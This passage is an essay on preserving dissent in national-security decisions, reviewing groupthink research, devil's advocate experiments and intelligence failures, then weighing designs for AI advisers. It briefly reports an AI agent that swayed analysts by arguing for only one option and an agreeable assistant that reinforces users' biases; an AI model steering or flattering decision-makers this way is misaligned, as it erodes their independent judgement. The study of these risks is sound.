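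Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected strongly to the invasion in a memorandum but said little at the meetings. Robert Kennedy told him at a party not to press his objections further because the president had made up his mind. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not tell the group that three officials outside it were strongly opposed. At the most important meeting, the president asked the members for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger. The consensus that Kennedy accepted was therefore partly an illusion, which he had helped to create.

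Janis proposed nine remedies. Among other things, leaders should keep their own preferences to themselves at first, have separate groups work on the same question, and make someone play devil's advocate whenever a meeting weighs its options. After reaching a preliminary consensus, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting where everyone voices any remaining doubts. He admitted that open debate can take too long in a crisis and that outside groups make leaks more likely.

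Groupthink theory became much more popular than its evidence justified. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes an experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two were supported, and seven had statistically significant results in the opposite direction. With that many tests, about one would normally reach significance by chance.

Historical studies support Janis's remedies more than his explanation. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews a study in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues reanalysed ten famous decisions. They found that faulty procedures and organisation went with premature agreement, but found no support for the idea that close-knit groups are the problem. In another study Esser reviews, Janis and two colleagues scored 19 international crises and found worse outcomes where the decision process had more faults. That could partly be hindsight,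 because historians who know that a decision failed will look harder for faults in how leaders made it.

Records released since the 1970s also suggest that Kennedy and President Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the war in Vietnam, mainly considered how much each option would hurt them politically. If so, advisers who argued more might not have changed either decision.

In another study covered by Esser's review, Clark McCauley distinguished advisers who privately disagree with a plan from those who have come to believe in it. McCauley concluded that the advisers on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam had mostly gone along in public without being convinced, whereas in four other cases the group believed in its decision. Advisers who are hiding doubts need permission to speak, but a second-chance meeting would achieve little if nobody has doubts to raise, and the challenge then has to come from outside.

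### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, thought that leaders should use the disagreements already inside a government. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he gave the leader three jobs: to make sure that every serious option has an advocate, to make up for what the weaker advocates lack, and to correct breakdowns in the process before they affect the choice.

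George set demanding conditions. The advocates need roughly comparable competence, information, staff, standing and bargaining skill. The president or someone close to the president must take part to keep the debate fair, and there must be time for real argument. George recognised that short crises strain the system just when a leader most needs it. He also cited complaints about "straw man" options, which officials add to a paper so that their preferred option looks like one choice among several. In the hypothetical crisis, the "do nothing" option on page nine is a straw man. None of the five advisers advocates it, and there are only forty minutes to find someone who will.

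Advisers can debate well and still lack the facts they need. In 1954 President Eisenhower's advisers argued vigorously about whether to intervene to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. George notes that none of them had an adequate analysis to argue from. The army chief, Matthew Ridgway, commissioned one, but it seems to have arrived after Eisenhower had decided to stay out.

I. M. Destler of the Brookings Institution doubted that the system could survive in a real bureaucracy. George wanted a neutral "custodian", such as the national security adviser, to manage the debate. Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George had defined this role carefully but paid very little attention to how the custodian would get the leverage to perform it. He also quoted Theodore Sorensen, a Kennedy aide, as saying that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing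 between advisers, and will be slow to overrule a cabinet officer whose prestige is at stake. A formal debate could put more of that prestige at stake, because advisers must commit themselves in front of their colleagues.

Thirty years later, in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), George and Eric Stern assessed George's own proposal. They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for easy evaluation.

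### The experiments

Most early experiments compared a devil's advocate with no challenge at all. Many also tested *dialectical inquiry*, in which the challenger attacks a plan's assumptions and offers a rival plan based on opposite ones. Typically, some participants received an expert's plan for a business problem, while others received the same plan with a critique or a counterplan. All participants then made forecasts or recommendations that the researchers could score.

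Charles Schwenk pooled these studies in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990). According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, people who had heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who had not. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) tested both techniques on groups of middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*. Both led to better decisions than consensus-seeking, but the managers were less willing to accept their groups' decisions. A president would have to take that reluctance seriously, since the advisers who lose the argument often have to carry out the decision.

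Nemeth asked how a devil's advocate compares with someone who really disagrees. In her first experiment, described in Spirituality & Health, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed an injury claim by computer. They didn't know that the researchers had scripted all the messages they received. Participants chose among eight levels of compensation, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and all of them initially chose less than $150,000. For some, the rest of the group agreed. Others heard from a member who argued for a much higher award, either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

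Participants then listed their thoughts about the claim. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the position they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried to make the devil's advocate as convincing as possible. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates who used the same script. The group knew that one advocate agreed with the view she was arguing and that another disagreed with it, but not what the third believed. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant then proposed as many solutions as they could. The devil's advocate's real opinion made no difference, and only the sincere dissenter, whom nobody had asked to object, led people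 to find more solutions and more creative ones.

Part of the explanation may be that assigned dissent carries less information than sincere dissent. Suppose five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, and four of them favour a strike. If the fifth sincerely objects, the chance that the strike is right is about 93%. If the fifth objects on instructions, the president learns nothing about that adviser's own view. That leaves four votes for the strike and none against, and the chance is about 97%.

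That can't explain why the devil's advocate who believed her own case, and was known to believe it, did no better than the others. Nemeth suggests a social explanation. People have little reason to engage with someone who is playing a part, because they can't persuade that person to change position, and a role-player doesn't show the courage that makes others wonder whether they are wrong. This may also be how a devil's advocate strengthens the original view. Members rehearse their own reasons against an opponent who isn't trying to win, and come away feeling that they have considered the other side.

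The "authentic" dissenter in these experiments was also following a script, so her effect depended on people believing she was sincere. Nemeth's team counted thoughts and solutions but did not establish whether anyone reached a better decision, which Schwenk's studies tried to measure. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey, comes closer to the work of advisers. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and recorded what further information each group asked for. Real disagreement among the members did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from collecting only evidence for their favourite option.

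The two lines of research are compatible. A devil's advocate is probably better than no challenge, and a dissenter the group believes is sincere is probably better than a devil's advocate. The amount of work put into the challenge may also matter. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth praises an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then defend the memo under questioning. She calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, but gives no figures on whether the firm's investments improved.

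### Israel's contrarian unit

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, largely because Israeli intelligence was convinced that Egypt would not start a war it could not win. On the advice of a commission of inquiry, military intelligence created a unit to challenge its own assessments. Its nickname is Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "on the contrary". (American agencies tried to set up a devil's advocacy programme after the same war, as Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, recounts.)

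The Israeli unit appeared well designed. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, wrote in 2007 that it had experienced, respected officers and sent its memos directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. It was sometimes right when others were wrong. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, the unit argued before the 2006 war in Lebanon that the militant group Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles. Naval intelligence disagreed, so an Israeli warship sailed near the Lebanese coast with its missile defences switched off, and a missile killed four people on board.

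In September 2023, Israel's security establishment believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet. The head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged this view four times that month, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He sent papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and repeated the argument at a strategic assessment session on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. Hamas attacked on 7 October.

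The officer gave this account in a letter two months after the attack, when he had good reason to stress how clear his warning had been. In his summary, the argument was about strategic trends, and "a confrontation" could have meant rocket fire as easily as an invasion.

Junior people had the specific evidence. Israel had captured a Hamas plan for a cross-border assault, and soldiers watching the border saw Hamas training for one, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*. A sergeant in signals intelligence emailed senior officers to warn that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me", in a version of the exchange quoted by the research institute IDA. The sergeant and the border observers had little influence, and the official contrarian, who could reach the leaders, offered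 only a general argument.

The unit had also become weaker. Bar (2024) reports in *7 October* that it had lost officers, that its commander held a lower rank than before, and that it no longer mattered by October 2023.

A larger staff would not have solved the unit's credibility problem. If the unit wrote 50 contrary papers and two turned out to be right, a minister who knew only that the unit disagreed should give each paper a 4% chance of being correct. Calling up the reserves 50 times would be ruinous, so the minister would have to judge each paper on its evidence. It is hard to say how often anyone did this well, because a warning that leads to precautions may prevent the attack that would have proved it right.

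### The 2002 Iraq estimate

In October 2002, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons in less than three weeks. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented because it saw no compelling case for that conclusion.

Much of the dispute concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. INR relied on centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy, who thought the tubes were poorly suited to that purpose and were probably for artillery rockets. After the invasion, American inspectors found no revived nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. But INR did not dissent from the estimate's mistaken judgement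 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

Few decision-makers seem to have studied the argument. The estimate was more than 90 pages long, and The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. A White House official acknowledged in 2003 that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole document. The classified summary included INR's alternative view, and National Journal later reported that a one-page version for Bush mentioned the dispute over the tubes. So some of the dissent reached the president, but without the reasoning that made it persuasive. The version released to the public left out INR's position on the nuclear programme.

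A more prominent dissent might not have changed the decision. Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer responsible for the region at the time, argued in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) that the administration had decided on war without relying on the agencies' assessments.

INR had more effect when it worked directly for the person using its advice. Before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, INR marked 38 claims in a draft of his speech as weak or unsupported. His team removed or changed 28 of them, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. The speech still contained serious errors, including Curveball's claim about mobile laboratories.

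### Team B

In 1976 a group of dissenters got much more attention and was wrong. Critics of the CIA believed it was underestimating the Soviet Union. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let three panels of outsiders review the same secret evidence its analysts had used. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, examined Soviet strategic aims under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its organisers chose members who already had a more pessimistic view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did.

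Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviets to build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the real number. It found no evidence that they could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed a system to do so anyway. Anne Hessing Cahn and John Prados describe these errors in *Team B* (1993).

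Pipes maintained that CIA analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It was fair to question that assumption, and Warsaw Pact plans revealed after the Cold War included heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe. But a CIA review later found that the agency's estimates from this period had overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. A helpful challenge would have pushed the analysts to predict slower modernisation, and nobody had appointed a panel to do that.

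Team B's members were sincere, so on Nemeth's account they should have stimulated better thinking even though they were wrong. But the exercise gave them little chance to do so, because someone leaked their conclusions to the press within weeks and hawks used them in the campaign against arms control. The debate was also unequal in the way George had warned about, with eminent outsiders confronting much more junior analysts.

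### What useful dissent needs

Independent information probably matters most to whether dissent works. INR could draw on specialists who understood centrifuges, whereas Team B mainly reinterpreted what the CIA already had. In the hypothetical crisis, a devil's advocate would need more than the briefing to find the missing exercise report, and so would the president's chatbot.

The objector also needs access to the leader, preferably in person, because a written dissent can go unread. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* considers having intelligence chiefs always bring along someone from their own organisation who disagrees with them, and calls the idea perfect but impractical. A leader deciding on war could surely include one such person, even if that is impractical for routine briefings.

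Sincere dissenters often need protection too. One of the Israeli border observers was told to stop talking "nonsense" about a Hamas attack or face a court martial, according to The Cipher Brief. Politicians can also punish dissent in milder ways. President Johnson used to greet his aide Bill Moyers with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Janis describes Moyers as a "domesticated" dissenter, who could express doubts as long as he kept them inside the group and didn't challenge its basic assumptions. Vice President Hubert Humphrey tried to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965, and Johnson's circle reportedly shut him out for months. The State Department now has a dissent channel through which staff can send contrary views to senior officials without fear of reprisal, but it can't make anyone act on those views.

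Built-in dissent depends on a leader who wants to hear objections. Israel has repeatedly reviewed its intelligence system after failures, but Roll finds in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?* that none of the reviews led to far-reaching reform, because institutions resisted and senior politicians lacked the resolve to impose it. Kennedy changed his habits after the Bay of Pigs, and by the missile crisis much the same advisers were arguing openly about what to do. The humiliation of the Bay of Pigs had given him a reason to want dissent that most leaders don't have when they need it.

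## Can an AI adviser be designed to preserve dissent?

An AI adviser has no career to lose, so fear of a superior will not stop it from objecting to a general's plan. It can also draft an objection in seconds, at any hour. But people tend to discount objections from someone whose job is to object, and they may discount a machine's objections too. Researchers and officials have proposed several designs for keeping alternatives and doubts in front of a decision-maker. Nobody seems to have tested one on a leader facing unanimous advisers, and most of the evidence comes from online volunteers, students and doctors.

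### Recording views before the AI system answers

In the hypothetical crisis, the president and the five advisers could each privately write down what they would do, how likely they think an attack is, and why, before anyone sees the AI system's assessment. The notes could give the president a reason to doubt the consensus: if an adviser wrote "wait" at one o'clock and recommends a strike at two, the president can ask what changed. If all five wrote "strike" before reading the shared briefing, their agreement deserves much more weight than if they formed it afterwards. The notes also offer some political cover, because an inquiry could see that the doubts came before the disaster.

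According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggested after Anthropic's trial that agents could ask for the user's own assessment first. The German site attributes the agent's influence to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal. It advises people to note their own leaning before they write a prompt, so that the first anchor is theirs. The trial provides only limited support for this approach, because even analysts who had already taken a side usually yielded to the agent.

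Recording a view can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the system's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A president who has written "wait" may likewise defend that answer instead of testing it.

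The advisers' notes should stay sealed until everyone has shared the evidence. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. Even sealed notes may not be candid, because a minister who expects an inquiry to read them will be tempted to write whatever looks safest.

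### Making people reason first

People can write down a view in ten seconds without thinking about it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to make people think harder. About 200 online participants looked for ingredient swaps that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before the advice appeared, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked. Taken together, these designs made people follow wrong advice less often than designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

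Participants still followed some wrong advice, and they disliked the most helpful designs the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so this design may be least effective for the leaders who most need it.

Training and explanations are not reliable substitutes, although they look easier. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI system. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the system's suggestions. In one case, a patient's blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, but the system suggested a different disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received.

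Physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the first group averaged about 62% on the cases with errors. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped, but it clearly did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. Bihorac also cites a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians whose accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. Showing them which parts of an X-ray the system had used did little to help.

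An AI adviser could also warn a group about its own reasoning without recommending anything. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which strategic analysts, former military advisers and others went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the last round, AI-based warnings marked the points where bias could enter. Such warnings have the advantage of not adding an AI recommendation to the consensus. But every group took the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement, and the workshop relied largely on participants' own reflections.

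### A case for more than one option

An AI adviser could also present the strongest honest case for each of two or three options and leave the leader to rank them. This would give the leader a visible alternative and address a problem in Anthropic's trial, where the researchers attributed the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. KIberblick reports that the researchers proposed having agents give the best argument for each option and point out each decision as they work. Turner suggests doing this through standing instructions for the agent to state its choices and explain why the analyst might reject them.

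The trial did not test these remedies, but two later studies tested something similar, according to Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an article the site labels as AI-generated. In *Agentic Path Maps*, a University of Washington study, 48 novice analysts reviewed results from a data-analysis agent. They rarely considered other ways of doing the analysis unless the software displayed some. When it did, they took about 138 seconds longer and deferred less to an extreme result, a medium-sized effect of 0.63 standard deviations. Showing nine alternatives had no clear benefit over showing three.

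In the other study, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built a tool called Sidecar, which shows users a card for each choice that their request left open. When someone asked for help with a shared meal, for example, one card showed the formula the agent had used to decide how many dishes to prepare. Among the sixteen people who tried it, the median rating for considering alternatives they would otherwise have missed rose from 4 to 6, while the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Both studies were small and short, with nothing at stake. Experts had also written the alternatives in *Agentic Path Maps*, so it's unclear whether an agent could supply equally good ones.

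In the hypothetical crisis, the president might read on one card that the ranking includes the chance of destroying the launchers but not the chance of starting a war. That would be more useful than another page on the strike. The extra reading time seems acceptable for one briefing, but if five ministries each sent one and each took 138 seconds longer to read, the president would lose more than 11 of the forty minutes. The finding about nine alternatives suggests that designers should keep the list short.

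The strongest objection to unranked options is false balance. Suppose a briefing makes two options look equally good, and the president therefore chooses the weaker one a quarter of the time. If the stronger option is right in 55% of such cases, the president's accuracy falls from 55% to 52.5%. If it is right in 90%, accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Leaving out the ranking therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on a close judgement call, but substantially when one option is plainly better.

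Someone then has to decide which kind of question the president is facing, and that decision can be biased. Staff could partly check it with a method based on the trial's instructions. They would ask a system to argue for each option in turn, but to concede if the data clearly favoured another. If it conceded on any option, the briefing should say so and rank the options. The check would miss a blind spot in the model, so a different model or a person should repeat it on important questions.

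### An AI devil's advocate

Designers can also have the system argue against whatever the group or another AI system recommends. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with online groups who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each group received a prediction from an AI model that was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few previous offences. The researchers had deliberately left such defendants out of the model's training data.

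The devil's advocate was a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. It challenged either the model's prediction or the group's majority opinion, and it either asked a few opening questions or took part throughout the discussion. Only the version that challenged the prediction and kept responding to the group's arguments made groups significantly better at judging when to rely on the model. The improvement came mainly from the kinds of cases the model had been trained on, not from those where it performed worst. Challenging the majority opinion made no significant difference.

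This result makes it less likely that a general-purpose objector would weaken a consensus. An attack on a specific recommendation may simply have given people more to check. As Buçinca and colleagues had also found, people disliked what helped them. Groups with the most effective devil's advocate performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A head of government who judged the tool by how meetings felt would probably stop using it.

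Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a stronger result by combining a devil's advocate with other help. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw six facts about each candidate, four that everyone had and two that nobody else had. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could reliably identify the best one only by combining what its members knew. Ministries that hold different pieces of intelligence face a similar problem.

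In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator monitored the text chat. Whenever someone posted a message, a model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message. If the highest score exceeded 70, the system wrote the intervention with that score. The system wasn't given the facts about the candidates or the identity of the best one. In some groups the facilitator wrote to everyone, and in others each member had a private facilitator.

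Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either kind of facilitator. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7. This is the best evidence so far that AI can help a group uncover information its members haven't shared with one another.

The study is weaker evidence for dissent. It did not test the devil's advocate separately, so the summaries and nudges may have caused most of the improvement. The facilitator also made groups more unanimous. The odds that all three members voted alike were more than four times as high as in groups without one, and members sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so some of the improvement may have come from groups where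 two were already right and the third came to agree. Participants also earned a bonus for unanimous correct votes. A leader who used such a system might well get better advice, but would also face unanimous advisers more often.

This facilitator also could not have found the exercise report in the hypothetical crisis, because none of the president's five advisers has seen it. Each group in the experiment, by contrast, collectively held all the facts it needed.

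### Speaking for a junior dissenter

An AI system could also pass on a real objection from someone who is afraid to raise it, as *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposed. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers gave the junior reasons to prefer a bolder option. The seniors believed they would decide afterwards whether the junior received a bonus.

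In some discussions, the AI system posted counterarguments of its own. In others, the junior could also send it a private message, which the system reworded and posted as its own. The seniors couldn't tell which of the system's messages came from the junior. Lee and colleagues expected this anonymity to protect juniors better than the counterarguments alone.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's view |
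|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling sidelined | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The disguise backfired for juniors, who watched their ideas fail under the AI system's name. One felt intimidated when the system's support brought the opinion no more recognition. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," a senior explained. The exact ratings are uncertain because there were only 24 juniors and each tried just one of the two AI designs. But the seniors' explanation fits what Charlan Nemeth found about assigned dissent among people.

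The plain counterarguments did better, although they hardly changed how safe juniors felt. They made some juniors feel less alone in disagreeing, which a junior in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) had also reported. But juniors still had little power, and groups across the experiment chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. Another junior in the 2025 study thought it was better to decide without AI if the outcome would be the same, because that took less energy.

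Disguising a dissenter also deprives the leader of information. In the earlier example, four advisers favour a strike and a fifth sincerely objects. A president who mistook the objection for a machine's routine counterargument would put the chance that the strike is right at about 97% instead of 93%. If a wrong strike would do 19 times as much harm as a wrong delay, the president should be at least 95% certain before striking, so the disguise would change the decision from delay to strike.

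A better design would tell the president that someone who worked on the briefing disagrees, and give the reason without naming them. This works only if many people contributed, since in a group of six everyone can guess who objected.

### Objections that come automatically

Leaders may also ignore, with some justification, an AI system that objects every time. Because it always objects, only the content of its objections can help, and a tired leader may stop reading them.

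A system that objects selectively provides more information. Suppose four in five recommendations are sound, and the system objects to 80% of the unsound ones and 20% of the sound ones.

| Out of 100 recommendations | Sound | Unsound | Chance that the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system objects | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| The system stays silent | 64 | 4 | 6% |

An objection from this system deserves a leader's full attention. Its silence is dangerous because a leader may treat it as approval, yet in four cases out of 100 the advice would be wrong and the system would not object. If the system shared a source with the advisers, it would tend to stay silent when they were all mistaken. The threshold of 70 that Córdova and colleagues used is one way to make interventions selective, but their system judged whether a discussion needed help, not whether the group was wrong.

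### Separate teams and separate models

Two teams could analyse the same crisis without seeing each other's work, either with different AI models or with one team working without AI. If the teams disagree, the leader has a reason to doubt the advice, and the second team may also develop an alternative. No experiment on leaders or their advisers seems to have tested this arrangement, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on the finding that AI agents can follow a majority.

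If each team is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), and when they agree they will be right about 84% of the time. A president who follows the teams when they agree and tosses a coin in the other 42% of cases will still be right just 70% of the time, the same as with one team. Their disagreement shows the president which decisions need more thought, but that helps only if there is time left for it.

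Different models often make the same mistakes, so separate AI teams would help less than they would if their errors were independent. A team without AI might make more varied errors, but it would also be slower, and its members could have read AI-written material without knowing it. Both teams also need access to the raw intelligence, because if they start from the same summary, they will reproduce its omissions.

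### Summaries that keep minority views

Every shortened version of a briefing could include each minority view and the main reason for it, and mark claims that depend on the same source. An AI system is well suited to this clerical work because it can keep each sentence linked to the report behind it. A president who sees that five recommendations depend on one source has a reason to doubt them, and the invented briefing hides that reason.

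The closest evidence that leaders would need such labels comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists treated AI predictions and their own information as statistically independent when they were not. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight. Access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the patient's background did. This suggests that the missing exercise report could be worth more to a president than another system's verdict, though reading a scan is very different from judging an adversary's intentions. The researchers did not test whether labelling the overlap would stop radiologists from treating the two sources as independent.

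Labels depend on what drafters disclose. An officer who asked a model which reports mattered might cite the reports but not the model. Automatic logs could partly solve this. Intelligence agencies also hide their sources' identities, so two reports from the same source can appear to come from different people, even to the person who writes the summary.

Compulsory minority views could also become a formality. If every summary must contain one, a department without real dissenters will invent a harmless objection that is easy to dismiss. Drafters should be able to report that nobody disagreed and how many people they asked.

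### The "Chief Skeptic" and the Kissinger problem

In Small Wars Journal, Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell of the US Army Command and General Staff College propose an AI "Chief Skeptic" for national security (*The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty*, 2026). They fear that an agreeable AI assistant would reinforce its users' biases. Their system would instead make planners consider rival explanations of the evidence and attach probabilities to their claims.

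For the rival explanations, they rely on *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists several explanations and asks how well each piece of evidence fits every one of them, instead of collecting support for a favourite. With invented numbers for the missile crisis, the method could look like this:

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it before an attack | Chance of seeing it during an exercise |
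|---|---|---|
| Launchers move up to the border | 90% | 80% |
| A report says an exercise is due this week | 20% | 90% |

If an attack and an exercise seem equally likely beforehand, the launchers raise the probability of an attack only from 50% to 53%, because both explanations predict them. Adding the report lowers it to 20%:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.20

The launchers frightened everyone, but they hardly help distinguish the two explanations. But the result depends heavily on the 20% in the table. Egypt disguised its preparations for war in October 1973 as a military exercise. If this neighbour would do the same before 80% of its attacks, a figure no model can look up, the probability of an attack returns to 50%.

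Small Wars Journal reports no test of the Chief Skeptic, and evidence on Heuer's method is not encouraging. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it might make judgements less consistent and less accurate. The analysts also skipped some of its steps. An AI system could prevent that, but whether this would improve the results would need to be tested.

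Woolley and McConnell also argue that demanding a probability of failure would have made the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger nearly indefensible. But Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, found that NASA managers already put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Asking for probabilities would have helped only if someone had noticed the gap and asked what explained it. An AI adviser could make such a gap visible by showing both estimates instead of an average.

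Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, are less sure that an AI adviser would weaken groupthink. Their exercise for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presented an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan to experts on technology and the region. They conclude that an AI system could introduce unfamiliar ideas, attack the preferred strategy and check whether the group had missed a major alternative. But one participant compared having such a system at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and if people regarded it as all-knowing, they could converge on its view and sideline the most experienced experts.

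An AI adviser's effect on dissent depends partly on its reputation. One with Kissinger's standing could break a consensus by objecting to it, but could just as easily create one by making a recommendation. This favours designs that supply evidence, objections and alternatives but never make recommendations.

The same workshop suggests that AI might not always leave leaders less time. When the organisers offered an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military action, the experts wanted to know how it worked before trusting its advice, and to compare that advice with the views of the people present. Considering this additional advice would take time. The delay could help a president who doubts the advisers, but it would be dangerous if the launchers were about to fire.

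Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn that the ministry that builds and owns the system could gain influence over the others. That is likely to be the defence ministry, which usually has the most money to spend, so even an AI devil's advocate might leave its assumptions unchallenged. A leader who wants dissent should have the foreign ministry or the leader's own office control at least one system.

### One crisis, two briefings

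The designs are easier to judge on the page. The front page of the briefing in the hypothetical crisis might read:

> **Recommendation: strike the launchers before dawn.**
>
> The neighbour has moved missile launchers up to the border and could fire within hours. A strike now has an 80% chance of destroying them.
>
> Options, in order of preference: (1) strike now; (2) strike tomorrow; (3) do nothing.
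>
> All five advisers support option 1.

Nothing here is false. A version designed to preserve dissent might use the same intelligence and the same estimates:

An AI adviser could help preserve dissent by setting out the case for each option and recording what the human advisers thought before they read an AI-drafted summary. Suppose a leader must decide by 2.40 a.m. whether to strike a neighbour's launchers now or warn the neighbour and wait. The launchers could fire within hours and may move by tomorrow. A strike has an 80% chance of destroying them and a 40% chance of starting a war. However, one report says the neighbour scheduled an exercise for this week, and nobody knows whether the exercise is real or a cover for an attack. The leader could instead move aircraft out of range, call the neighbour's chief of staff and reassess at dawn, or strike sooner if crews prepare to fire. Waiting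 in this way has a 50% chance of removing the threat and a 15% chance of war, so it is the better choice if avoiding a war matters more than about 1.2 times as much as removing the launchers. The brief would include all of this, along with the fact that all five advisers favour striking but relied on the same AI-drafted summary, which omitted the exercise report. Before reading it, three favoured striking and two were undecided.

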